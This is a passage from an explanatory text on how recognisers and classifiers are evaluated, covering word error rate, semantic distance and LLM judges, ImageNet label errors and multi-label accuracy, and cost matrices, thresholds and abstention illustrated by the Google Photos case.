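When a transcript is meant for people to read, researchers can ask readers which version is better. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026), 119 people compared automatic transcripts of sentences from English audiobooks. For each sentence, they saw the correct text and two transcripts, and chose the transcript that better preserved the meaning, read more fluently and was easier to understand. They were unanimous on 48% of the 1,000 pairs, and the researchers used only those pairs to test the metrics. The transcript the readers chose had the lower WER in 75.5% of those pairs and the lower character error rate in 86.3%. Of all the metrics tested, WER matched the readers' choices least often.

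Part of the problem is that WER is too coarse for single sentences. In a five-word sentence, each error adds 20 percentage points, so two different transcripts can easily tie. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports ties separately for HATS, a similar test with 900 sentences from French radio and television. Where readers were unanimous, WER matched their choice on 63% of pairs, tied on 23% and contradicted it on 14%. CER matched their choice on 77%, tied on 17% and contradicted it on 6%. Ties matter less when comparing whole systems, because differences add up over thousands of sentences, so agreement on single sentences probably understates how well WER ranks recognisers.

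CER had a smaller advantage in the ratings collected by Thennal D K and colleagues. In each of three languages, 20 people rated four transcripts of 50 recordings. The average rank correlation with their ratings was 0.70 for WER and 0.75 for CER in English, 0.47 and 0.51 in Malayalam, and 0.41 and 0.46 in Arabic. When the researchers applied Whisper's normaliser to the English texts, the correlations fell to 0.36 and 0.51, perhaps because the raters cared about the capitals and punctuation that it removes. The raters had no particular use in mind, so their ratings may not carry over to a court or a hospital.

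### Semantic distance

Semantic distance, or SemDist, compares the meanings of two texts instead of their words. Kim, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Distance*, proposed it because programs that act on speech usually need the right meaning more than the exact wording. The calculation has four steps:

1. Split the reference and the output into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. Use a language model to turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. Tokens with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors.
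3. Combine the vectors of each text into one, for example by averaging them.
4. Measure how far apart the two resulting vectors point.

If r is the vector for the reference and h the vector for the output, then

SemDist = 1 − (r · h) / (|r| |h|).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between r and h, so two vectors that point the same way have a distance of 0. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If r is (3, 4) and h is (4, 3), r · h is 24 and each vector has length 5. The cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, so the distance is 0.04.

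In the French test, a good version of SemDist agreed with unanimous readers on 90% of pairs. It almost never ties, so it disagreed with them on the other 10%, while CER disagreed on 6%. SemDist ranks many pairs that CER scores as equal, but it gets some of them wrong.

A single important word can also get lost when the vectors are combined. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "depart at fifteen" and "depart at fifty", which differ by one word but give a traveller different departure times. The missing "no" in the asthma sentence poses the same problem. A distance of 0.04 is also hard to interpret because it doesn't correspond to any number of wrong words.

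The result also depends heavily on which language model is used and how its vectors are combined. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues tried 22 models with seven ways of combining the vectors, and agreement with unanimous readers ranged from 59% to 89%. Models trained specifically to produce vectors for whole texts did best. In the English test, the best version of SemDist agreed with readers slightly more often than CER did, but the difference could be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues also picked that version after trying many on the same data, so its score is probably inflated.

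### Language models as judges

A large language model can also compare the texts directly. In the French test, Bañeras-Roux and colleagues told the model what a reference is, showed it one solved example, and gave it a new reference with two faulty transcripts. They asked it to explain its reasoning and then choose the better transcript. When readers were unanimous, GPT-4.1 made the same choice on 94% of pairs, and Qwen3.5-35B, which anyone can download, did so on 92%. The smallest model they tried scored 50%, the same as chance. On all pairs, including those that divided the readers, GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority 79% of the time.

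This shows which of two transcripts is better but not how bad either one is. For the clinical utterances, Ellis and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign one of the three levels of impact. A program improved Gemini's instructions by trying them on labelled examples and revising them after mistakes. On 50 utterances that the program hadn't used, Gemini matched the agreed labels in 90% of cases. The two clinicians' first judgements matched them in 94% and 80%. The clinicians had settled the labels between them, so those two figures probably overstate their accuracy. With so few test cases, Gemini's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%.

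A judge can also assess one error at a time. The method in *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first divides the differences between the texts into short segments. For each segment, a language model answers set questions about how the meaning changes and whether a reader could recover it from the ten utterances before and after. Fixed rules then determine from the answers whether the error matters. Five people also judged 600 segments. The method found 83% of the errors that most of them considered serious, and 86% of the errors it flagged were in that group. When the same model gave its verdict without the set questions, the figures were 73% and 76%.

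Gu and colleagues consider the method fairly insensitive to the choice of judge. Their overall scores support this, but the share of serious errors that the judges found ranged from 73% for GPT-5.5 to 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna, which also raised more false alarms. Two teams using different judges could therefore report quite different numbers of serious errors for the same transcript.

Lu and colleagues object that judges are expensive to run regularly and that their scores vary with the wording of the instructions. They use a large model to help build training examples, then train a much smaller one to predict how much a transcript distorts the situation the speaker described. The smaller model is cheaper to run and always gives the same pair of texts the same score. But that score can still be wrong, and the smaller model may learn the large one's mistakes.

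### The minimum-edit method

WER gives an error count that people can understand, while SemDist takes some account of meaning. In *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors*, Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026) try to combine these advantages by finding the smallest number of corrections that would make a transcript acceptable.

Their program first lists the errors by aligning the output with the reference. If the SemDist between the two texts is below a chosen threshold, the count of corrections is zero. Otherwise, the program tries correcting each error alone, then every pair of errors, and so on, until the SemDist of a corrected version falls below the threshold. Ideally, "a patient has no histories of asthma" would need no corrections and the version without "no" would need one, which would rank them correctly, but this only works if SemDist treats the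 missing "no" as a large change.

The number of versions doubles with each error. A transcript with 5 errors has up to 32 versions to score, and one with 20 can have more than a million. Correcting an error can also make the text worse. If the reference contains "state-of-the-art" and the output "state of the art", correcting only the substitution produces "state-of-the-art of the art".

The result also depends on the threshold. Nearly every error needs correcting at a very low threshold, which makes the method close to WER, and almost every transcript is acceptable as it stands at a very high one. The researchers chose the threshold that agreed best with readers in the French test. When it counted words, the method agreed with unanimous readers on 67.9% of pairs, compared with 62.5% for WER and 88.8% for SemDist alone. When it counted characters, it agreed on 79.4%, compared with 74.8% for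 CER. Even these modest gains over WER and CER may not hold up on new data, because the researchers tuned the threshold on the same pairs.

Turning SemDist into a count of serious errors loses most of its advantage. The researchers suggest that readers care more about how severe errors are than how many are serious. The method may be more useful for finding the errors that matter. Correcting nouns, names and verbs improved SemDist most, while correcting conjunctions and pronouns made little difference.

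### When word error rate ranks systems correctly

WER has advantages over these alternatives. Thennal D K and colleagues prefer CER, but they describe WER as simple, easy to calculate and easy to reproduce. *Semantic-WER* (2021) calls WER direct and objective while proposing a weighted version. Anyone who applies the same rules to the same texts gets the same WER and can look up every error it counts.

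WER is probably also harder to game than a score from a language model. If the test set and scoring rules are fixed, a developer can lower WER only by matching more of the reference, whereas a language model may also give a high score to wording that only seems right. Developers can still tune a recogniser to a public test set, though.

Another argument for WER is that it ranks systems correctly when they differ by a lot. A good recent test comes from Gu and colleagues, who ran seven recognisers on Mandarin lessons and English TED talks. They counted all errors, then only the errors in segments that their judge considered serious. Both rates are per 100 Chinese characters or English words in the reference.

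| System | All errors | Errors that change the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-Filetrans | 9.64% | 3.60% |
| Doubao Filetrans | 11.13% | 3.42% |
| SenseVoice | 11.87% | 5.43% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 12.97% | 6.08% |
| Paraformer | 15.04% | 6.09% |
| Whisper v3 turbo | 23.19% | 15.16% |
| Whisper v3 | 24.41% | 16.05% |

The two columns agree on the order of 20 of the 21 pairs of systems, differing only on the top two. In one talk, Qwen3-ASR-Filetrans dropped "not" from "you have not changed the story". Doubao kept "not" but added "uh, well" at the start of the sentence, so its transcript had the right meaning but twice the WER.

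Small differences in the last column may not mean much either, because the judge misses about one serious error in six. The top two systems may preserve meaning equally well, even though their overall error rates differ by 1.5 points. Qwen3-ASR and Paraformer differ by 2.1 points overall but are almost identical on serious errors. The 8-point gap between Paraformer and the better Whisper model, however, reflects a large difference in how well they preserve meaning. The gaps at the top of the Open ASR Leaderboard are much smaller than any of these, so the ranking there doesn't show which system preserves meaning best.

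The audiobook test shows a similar pattern. The same two of the four recognisers are worst by both WER and CER, but the two metrics give different rankings for the best two, whose WERs are 3.10% and 3.28%.

Even a large gap in WER doesn't always show which transcript is more useful. The travel grammar's WER was 3.8 points higher than the standard model's, and the better setting for translation raised WER by 4.9 points. In both cases, the researchers had adjusted one system to suit the next step and the other to predict or match words. WER is more reliable when the systems have similar aims and tend to make similar kinds of errors. Buyers can't assume this when they compare older recognisers with newer ones built on large language models. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* reports preliminary tests in which the newer kind was noticeably better at names and specialist terms.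 WER can understate this advantage because such words make up a small share of most speech.

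## Computing image classification accuracy and correcting its labels

Accuracy is simpler to compute than word error rate, because a classifier gives one answer per picture and there is nothing to align. Most of the problems come from the labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph that ImageNet labels "monitor". The picture also contains a desk, a mouse, a keyboard, a lamp, a desktop computer and a studio couch, and ImageNet has a class for each of them. A classifier that answers "desk" gets no credit.

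### Top-1, top-5 and multi-label accuracy

A classifier gives every class a score, and sorting the scores produces a ranked list of guesses. For picture i, let yᵢ be the stored label, pᵢ the first guess, Tᵢ the first five guesses and Lᵢ the set of all labels that people accept as correct. Over N pictures:

- top-1 accuracy = (number of pictures where pᵢ = yᵢ) / N
- top-5 accuracy = (number of pictures where yᵢ is in Tᵢ) / N
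- multi-label accuracy = (number of pictures where pᵢ is in Lᵢ) / N

Suppose a classifier gives these answers for five pictures:

| Stored label | First guess | Stored label in first five guesses? | Labels people accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| monitor | desk | yes | monitor, desk, mouse and four others |
| passenger car | school bus | no | school bus |
| dough | jigsaw puzzle | yes | dough |
| hammer | hammer | yes | hammer, screwdriver, power drill, carpenter's kit |
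| whippet | whippet | yes | whippet |

Top-1 accuracy is 2 in 5, or 40%. Top-5 and multi-label accuracy are both 80%, but they count different pictures as wrong. Multi-label accuracy rightly counts "jigsaw puzzle" as a mistake and "school bus" as correct, while top-5 accuracy does the opposite.

The organisers of the ImageNet Challenge let a classifier make five guesses per picture, so that it would not be penalised for naming an object that was present but unlabelled (ImageNet, 2012). Their formula also allowed for several labels per picture, though that year's data had only one. Five guesses help with pictures of several objects, such as the desk, but Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that they inflate accuracy on pictures of a single object, where four of the five guesses must be wrong.

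### How each picture got its label

Tsipras and colleagues trace many of the faults in the labels to the way the organisers collected them:

1. They chose the classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, so that "whippet" sits under "dog". The 2012 rules state that the 1,000 classes don't overlap.
2. They searched the web for each class by its synonyms, also adding the name of the class above it, as in "whippet dog", and repeated the searches in several languages. The class they were searching for became the proposed label of every picture found.
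3. They showed paid online workers a description of one class and a grid of pictures, and asked them to select every picture that contained an object of that class, ignoring any clutter.
4. They kept the pictures that a convincing majority of workers had selected.

This produced 1.2 million training pictures and 150,000 for testing. Most researchers report accuracy on the 50,000 test pictures with public labels, which are officially called the validation set.

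No one looked at a picture and chose the best of the 1,000 labels. The desk photograph is probably labelled "monitor" because a search for monitors found it. Labels assigned this way can be arbitrary. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found exact copies of 797 validation pictures in the training set, and every copy had a different label from the validation picture. They could check 331 of the copies against fuller lists of labels, and the training label was also correct for 66% of them.

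Asking workers a yes-or-no question also left errors in the labels. Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 validation pictures, ten per class, and collected other plausible labels from ten models' guesses. They asked people the original question about each label separately. For nearly 40% of the pictures, people selected another label at least as often as the stored one. When people saw the candidates together and had to choose one for the main object, they settled on far fewer labels.

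### Several objects, overlapping classes and wrong labels

Of those 10,000 pictures, 2,156 contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of these, most people thought the main object was something other than the stored label. Tsipras and colleagues note that the organisers had welcomed cluttered pictures as true to life in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). But top-1 accuracy, which accepts only the stored label, was about 10 points lower on pictures with several objects. The difference almost disappeared under multi-label accuracy.

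Models still guessed the stored label more often than they should have been able to. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a perfect but unbiased classifier, which picks at random among the correct labels, would match the stored label "desktop computer" 30% of the time, because most of those pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two of the best models then available matched it 71% of the time. They had apparently learned which kinds of desk picture a search for "desktop computer" tends to return. This raises top-1 accuracy without making a model better at recognizing the objects in a picture.

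Some classes overlap despite the rules. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook". *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "tusker", which means any animal with tusks and so includes every African elephant. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of classes that no model could tell apart much better than chance.

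Other labels are wrong. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) catalogued the known problems, and members of the same group in Prague then relabelled the whole validation set. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), they trained seven annotators, who studied related classes together and drew a box around each object. The annotators judged about 12% of the stored labels incorrect. In 8.3% of all pictures they found objects from other ImageNet classes instead, and in 3.8% they found nothing from the list. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, which the team confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

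The 12% figure is uncertain. Vasudevan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of just under 6%, from a project in which online workers checked labels that a program had flagged as suspicious. The Prague annotators looked at every picture, but they rewrote some class definitions and weren't wildlife experts, so some of their corrections may be wrong.

### How many apparent errors were real

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set to find out how many apparent errors were due to the labels. They collected candidate labels from six models and kept the stored label wherever all six agreed with it. For the other 24,889 pictures, five people judged up to eight candidates at a time, answering yes, no or maybe to each. A statistical method then combined their answers, giving more weight to reliable raters. This left 57,553 labels on 46,837 pictures, and the researchers dropped the other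 3,163, which had no labels left.

A classifier that reproduced every stored label would have 100% top-1 accuracy against those labels but only 90.0% against the new ones. Two models of the time scored slightly higher on the new labels, at 90.5% and 90.6%. BiT-L was used to help propose the candidate labels, which may have raised its score, but Noisy Student was not.

Vasudevan and colleagues used experts instead of online workers. They tested ViT-3B, a large model with a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%, on 20,000 pictures that already had multi-label annotations. It still made 676 apparent mistakes. Five of the researchers reviewed these using labelling guides and image searches, and discussed every new answer they disagreed on. They concluded that in 298 cases, or 44%, the model's answer was correct or unclear, or the label was faulty. For example, they accepted "taxi" for an ordinary-looking yellow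 car after identifying a bridge in the background and looking up the city's taxis.

ViT-3B was wrong on 10.5% of the validation pictures when scored against the stored labels. When scored by multi-label accuracy, it was wrong on 3.7% of the 20,000 pictures before the review and 2.1% after it. If those pictures are typical, about four in five of its top-1 errors were not real errors.

The other 378 mistakes were real, and the panel considered about 41% of them major, meaning they would be obviously wrong to someone who knew the classes. In one, the model answered "desktop computer" for another desk scene, which had a mouse and a monitor but no computer. The same answer would have been correct for the first desk photograph.

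### Whether more accurate models make more reasonable mistakes

Despite these findings, several results suggest that top-1 accuracy was still meaningful in 2020. Tsipras and colleagues took model answers that didn't match the stored label and asked people whether the picture contained the object named. People agreed more often with these supposed mistakes when they came from more accurate models. Across all answers, including those that matched the stored label, people accepted the best models' answers almost as often as ImageNet's own labels. The raters weren't experts, though, and ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, so the wrong breed would often have seemed reasonable to them.

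Peychev and colleagues tested the idea on 962 models, far too many for a panel to review. Their program first removes errors caused by overlapping classes or missing labels. The missing labels alone accounted for up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors. It then looks for an explanation of each remaining error:

- The answer is a similar class, such as a cornet for a French horn.
- The picture shows something that isn't on the list, and the answer is the nearest class that is.
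- The object is an unusual example of its class.
- The answer often appears alongside what is in the picture, as skis do with a ski mask.

Errors that fit none of these count as severe. As top-1 accuracy rose, the share of errors that were severe fell. For pictures of manufactured objects, it fell about three times as steeply once models passed 80% accuracy.

"Severe" is a narrow category because the program picks the mildest explanation that fits an error. For example, it probably wouldn't count "desktop computer" as a severe error for a photo of a desk with no computer. It classified only 16% of ViT-3B's 378 real errors as severe, whereas the expert panel had classified 41% as major. But the program treated every model the same way, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages.

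The panel itself saw no clear trend in the share of mistakes that were major as accuracy rose. A second model, Greedy Soups, had a slightly higher top-1 accuracy of 90.9%, and 36% of its real mistakes were major, compared with 41% for the first model. That difference could be due to chance, and comparing two models of similar accuracy can't show much of a trend. But Greedy Soups made fewer major mistakes, about 89 against 155, because it made fewer mistakes altogether.

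### Whether corrected labels change the ranking

Beyer and colleagues publish both scores for 29 models, which form 406 pairs. The new labels change which model scores higher in only two pairs, and the original scores in each of those pairs were less than half a point apart.

However, each extra point of top-1 accuracy came with a gain of only 0.51 points on the new labels among the more accurate half of the models, compared with 0.86 among the less accurate half. Part of the later progress seems to have come from predicting ImageNet's labelling habits, as with the desktop computers.

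All those models had a similar education, since most had learned from ImageNet's own training labels. Newer models vary more. Volkov and colleagues compared three kinds on the 48,114 pictures that show at least one ImageNet class:

| Model | Kind | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | uses ImageNet's training labels | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | uses ImageNet's training labels | 89.8% | 90.5% |
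| EfficientNetV2 | uses ImageNet's training labels | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP2-g | matches pictures with text | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| DINOv3 | uses ImageNet's training labels | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| SigLIP2 | matches pictures with text | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| SigLIP | matches pictures with text | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | language model that accepts pictures | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | language model that accepts pictures | 71.0% | 77.0% |
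| Gemma 4 | language model that accepts pictures | 69.5% | 74.9% |

The corrected labels reverse the order of 4 of the 45 pairs of models. In each, a SigLIP model overtakes EfficientNetV2 or DINOv3, which had led by at most 1.6 points. An earlier paper, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), compared 13 models on 625 relabelled classes, leaving out most of the wildlife that only experts can identify. Relabelling reversed 5 of its 78 pairs, again in favour of SigLIP models, which had trailed by at most 2.0 points. A top-1 lead of less than about two points is therefore weak evidence that a model is more accurate when only one of the two has learned from ImageNet's labels.

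EVA-02 gained almost nothing from the corrections, whereas the expert review of 2022 removed most of a top model's errors. The 2022 panel checked only answers that had counted as wrong, so its review could only raise the score. Volkov and colleagues relabelled every picture, so a model also lost credit wherever it had matched a wrong label. Their published figures imply that about two-thirds of EVA-02's remaining errors are on the 4,150 pictures where the annotators replaced the stored label with another. On the other pictures it scores 96.8%.

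### Language models that accept pictures

Correcting the labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by five points, but it still trails EVA-02 by almost 14. On some of the hardest pictures, where the annotators replaced the stored label with a single different one, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time, compared with 36% for EVA-02. Models that depend less on ImageNet's training labels have less opportunity to learn the errors in them.

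Language models' low overall scores also depend on how the evaluator puts the question. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the same 625 pictures in several ways and scored it by the original labels. It scored 99.6% when choosing between the original label and three random alternatives. When the three alternatives were ones that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right answer, GPT-4o scored 90.7%. With all 1,000 classes to choose from, it scored 74.7%. A score from a four-option test therefore can't be compared with an ordinary top-1 score.

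Language models also give answers that aren't on the list, even when told to choose from it. LLaVA-OneVision did this for 27% of pictures. Kisel and colleagues replaced each of these answers with the class whose name was closest in meaning, which raised the model's accuracy on corrected labels from 52.8% to 62.8%. Sometimes no replacement is right, as when GPT-4o answered "seagull" for a picture of a bird that the annotators had labelled an albatross. ImageNet has no seagull class.

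GPT-4o could also correct the annotators. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to recheck pictures where they had replaced the stored label and GPT-4o disagreed with the replacement. The annotators saw the competing answers without knowing where each came from, and about half the time they adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside their own. Even careful relabelling had left many errors in the difficult pictures. Volkov and colleagues later showed annotators the answers of such models during a check of the full set. The researchers acknowledge that this may nudge annotators towards the models' choices, which could slightly favour GPT-5.4 and its relatives.

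### How many labels a picture should have

Correcting labels requires deciding which objects in a picture count. Beyer and colleagues give several classes to 15% of the pictures, and Volkov and colleagues give several to 33%. For a newer set of test pictures, Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024) put the share at 48% in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*.

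Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object. The annotators zoomed in on a picture of a fountain and labelled a T-shirt and a sock that covered only a few dozen pixels. Because the number of labels depended on how hard each person looked, the team restricted labels to objects that stand out at first sight. This restriction affects scores, because each extra label gives a classifier another answer that counts as correct.

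Multi-label accuracy also gives every accepted answer equal credit. For the desk photograph, "studio couch" scores as high as "desk", though few people would call it a picture of a studio couch. Volkov and colleagues mark the objects that people notice immediately, which would allow a stricter score.

They also tested the models on one object at a time. They cropped each labelled object with as much of its surroundings as possible without touching another labelled object, which gave 38,628 crops. EVA-02 had led SigLIP2-g by 2.4 points on whole pictures, but SigLIP2-g led on the crops, by 78.9% to 77.8%. Models trained on ImageNet learn from whole pictures and lose more accuracy when the surroundings are gone. For a system that must name one item at a time, such as a camera at a shop checkout, the ranking on crops is probably the better guide.

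## Giving classification mistakes different costs

Correcting a dataset's labels changes which answers count as wrong, but accuracy still weights every wrong answer equally. Mistaking a pedestrian for road lowers a classifier's accuracy no more than mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier.

A cost matrix lets the designer distinguish between such mistakes. It has a row for each answer the classifier can give and a column for each true class, and each cell holds the cost of giving that answer when that class is correct. *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* points out that the ordinary error rate is a special case, with 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else:

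| Answer | Truth: person | Truth: dog | Truth: road |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| road | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With these costs, the average cost per picture is the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is 1 minus that share. Anyone who ranks classifiers by accuracy is therefore using this cost matrix, intentionally or not.

Most classifiers also use it when they pick an answer. They calculate a probability for each class and choose the most likely one. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, show that this amounts to giving every mistake the same cost. If c(k, y) is the cost of answering k when the truth is y, and p(y) is the probability of y, the general rule is to choose the answer k with the lowest expected cost:

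Σ c(k, y) p(y), added up over all classes y.

In one example, a car's camera sees something that has a 60% probability of being street and a 40% probability of being a dog. Mistaking a dog for street costs 2, and mistaking street for a dog costs 1. Answering "street" has an expected cost of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and answering "dog" has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. "Dog" is therefore the better answer, although "street" is more likely to be right. Only the ratios between costs matter, so doubling all of them would not change the choice.

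### The Google Photos case

In June 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google's new Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped using the label.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) says Google almost certainly trained the system to minimise a loss that weighted every error equally. Calling a person a gorilla would then have counted the same as confusing two breeds of terrier. He points out that the public reaction showed neither Google nor its users saw the two mistakes as equal.

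This is an inference, and Russell says it is unclear exactly how the error occurred. Google never publicly explained the cause, but one of its engineers, Yonatan Zunger, mentioned more general problems at the time. According to Techdirt (2020), he said that the software had earlier tagged people of all races as dogs and that it struggled with poor lighting and low resolution. In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), two former employees said more specifically that the training data had too few photos of Black people and that Google had asked too few employees to try the feature before its release.

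Both explanations could be true. A shortage of photos would explain why the system gave "gorilla" a high probability, and equal costs would explain why it then showed the label. Unequal costs might have prevented the mistake, but only if the probabilities weren't too far wrong. Suppose that calling a person a gorilla costs 1,000 and calling a gorilla a person costs 1. If the system gives "gorilla" a probability of 90% and "person" 10%, answering "gorilla" has an expected cost of 100 and answering "person" only 0.9, so it answers "person". If poor training data leads it to give "gorilla" 99.99%, answering "gorilla" has an expected cost of 0.1 and answering "person" almost 1, so it still shows the insulting label.

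Google's lasting response was to block the words. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (January 2018) reported a test with 40,000 images in which searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, while "baboon" and "orangutan" worked. Google confirmed blocking the four terms. When The New York Times tried 44 images in 2023, the app found no baboons or orangutans either, so Google seems to have extended the block. A spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app also failed to find these animals.

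Blocking a label has the same effect as setting the penalty for a false "gorilla" so high that the classifier never gives that answer, however probable it is. This prevents the insult but also leaves real gorillas unlabelled, even in clear pictures. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that she had supported the removal "at least for a while", because people seldom need to label a gorilla. The block also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the underlying recogniser has improved. In the newspaper's test, Google Lens, a related search tool, gave no name for a gorilla but returned photos of other gorillas, which suggests that the software could recognise the animal.

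### An example with 1,000 scans

Equal costs are especially misleading when one class is rare. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest scans, and 50 of them show pneumonia. A program that calls every scan healthy is right 950 times. A classifier that finds 45 of the 50 cases but raises 100 false alarms makes 105 mistakes, so it has lower accuracy. Now suppose that a missed case costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1:

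| | Calls every scan healthy | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 0 | 45 |
| Cases missed | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 89.5% |
| Total cost | 50 × 20 = 1,000 | 5 × 20 + 100 × 1 = 200 |

The more accurate program's mistakes cost five times as much as the other's. Even calling every scan ill, which would be only 5% accurate, would cost slightly less than calling every scan healthy, because the 950 false alarms would cost 950 in total.

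Doctors may reasonably disagree about whether a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but they don't need to agree on a figure to choose between these two programs. If a missed case is c times as bad as a false alarm, the first program's mistakes add up to 50c and the classifier's to 5c + 100, so the classifier is better whenever c is more than about 2.2. A buyer can often choose by working out the ratio at which the ranking changes and judging whether the real ratio is likely to be above or below it.

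### The probability at which to act

The same costs also determine how probable pneumonia must be before a classifier should raise an alarm. Let p be the probability that a scan shows pneumonia, c_FN the cost of a missed case (a false negative) and c_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Correct answers cost nothing.

Calling the scan healthy is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Raising an alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. The alarm is cheaper when

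(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a false alarm has a cost of 1 and a missed case of pneumonia has a cost of 20, the threshold for raising an alarm is a probability of 1/21, or about 4.8%. A scan with a 10% probability of pneumonia should therefore raise an alarm, because the expected cost is 0.9 for raising an alarm and 2 for calling the scan healthy. If the two mistakes have the same cost, the threshold is 50%, which gives the usual rule of picking the more likely answer.

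Because the costs are applied after training, hospitals with different needs can use the same model. A hospital with few doctors to follow up alarms might set the cost of a false alarm at 4 instead of 1, which raises its threshold to 4/24, or about 17%.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies. If a model gives a group of scans a 3% probability of pneumonia and 10% of them have it, the rule labels them all healthy. That costs an average of 2 per scan, while raising an alarm for every scan would have cost 0.9. Measuring accuracy doesn't expose this fault, because with equal costs the threshold is 50%, and the scans would be labeled healthy at either 3% or 10%.

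### Answering "don't know"

A classifier can also leave a case to someone else. In a cost matrix, "don't know" is an extra row. Suppose that passing a scan to a specialist costs 0.5, whatever the truth, and that the specialist always gets it right. The best choice is still the one with the lowest expected cost:

| Probability of pneumonia | Call it healthy | Raise an alarm | Pass it on | Best choice |
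|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | healthy |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | pass it on |
| 70% | 14.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | alarm |

Passing a scan on, at a cost of r, is the best choice when r is below both p × c_FN and (1 − p) × c_FP. With these figures, p must be between 2.5% and 50%. *Humble Machines* (2022) draws this range as a grey band around the threshold, within which the decision goes back to a person.

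The band narrows as specialists become more expensive. At the threshold of 1/21, both answers have an expected cost of 20/21, or about 0.95, so passing a scan on is never worthwhile if it costs more than that. The cost r should also include the expected cost of specialists' mistakes.

Google's *AI Outside In* describes a similar choice in airport security, where staff set body scanners to raise frequent false alarms because a false alarm leads only to a manual check, while a missed threat could be far worse.

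In a photo app, "don't know" can mean showing no label. The user loses little, and the app can do this only for doubtful pictures, whereas blocking the word "gorilla" also affects clear ones.

### Treating the costs themselves as uncertain

A system with two labels can make only two kinds of mistake, but one with 1,000 labels can make 999,000, and each needs a cost. Russell argues that Google would have found it very difficult to specify so many costs in advance, even if it had tried. He proposes that the program instead start with a range of possible cost matrices and a probability for each. It would label a picture when doing so is safe under all the plausible matrices, leave other pictures unlabelled, and ask people questions such as whether it is worse to call a dog a cat or a person an animal.

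A small example shows how asking can help. Suppose a photo has a 95% chance of showing class B and a 5% chance of showing class A. Leaving it unlabelled costs 0.2, and labelling a B as A costs 1. The designers think labelling an A as B probably costs 1 too, but they see a 10% chance that people would find it deeply offensive, in which case it would cost 1,000.

If the program has to decide without asking, only the average cost of the mistake with the uncertain cost matters, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9. The expected cost is then about 5 for answering "B", 0.95 for answering "A", and 0.2 for leaving the photo unlabelled, which is the best choice. If the program asks and learns that the mistake costs 1, it can answer "B" at an expected cost of 0.05. If it learns that the mistake costs 1,000, it still leaves the photo unlabelled. Asking therefore lowers the expected cost from 0.2 to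 0.065. The saving is small for one photo, but the program can reuse what it learns for every later photo with the same pair of classes.

*Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) had already described a classifier for cases where the costs aren't known exactly. Russell's version stands out because it asks questions, and it belongs to a broader proposal that machines should be unsure what people want and learn it from them. In an example reported by Quanta Magazine, a robot can book a hotel room that could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to its owner. If all those values are equally likely, booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking first raises the average to 18, because the owner can refuse a booking with negative value.

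Russell thinks the broader proposal is difficult mainly because people often act against their own preferences and because those preferences change. The problem is simpler for a photo app because its designers can ask people directly about particular mistakes, though those people may disagree with each other.

### Asking people what mistakes cost

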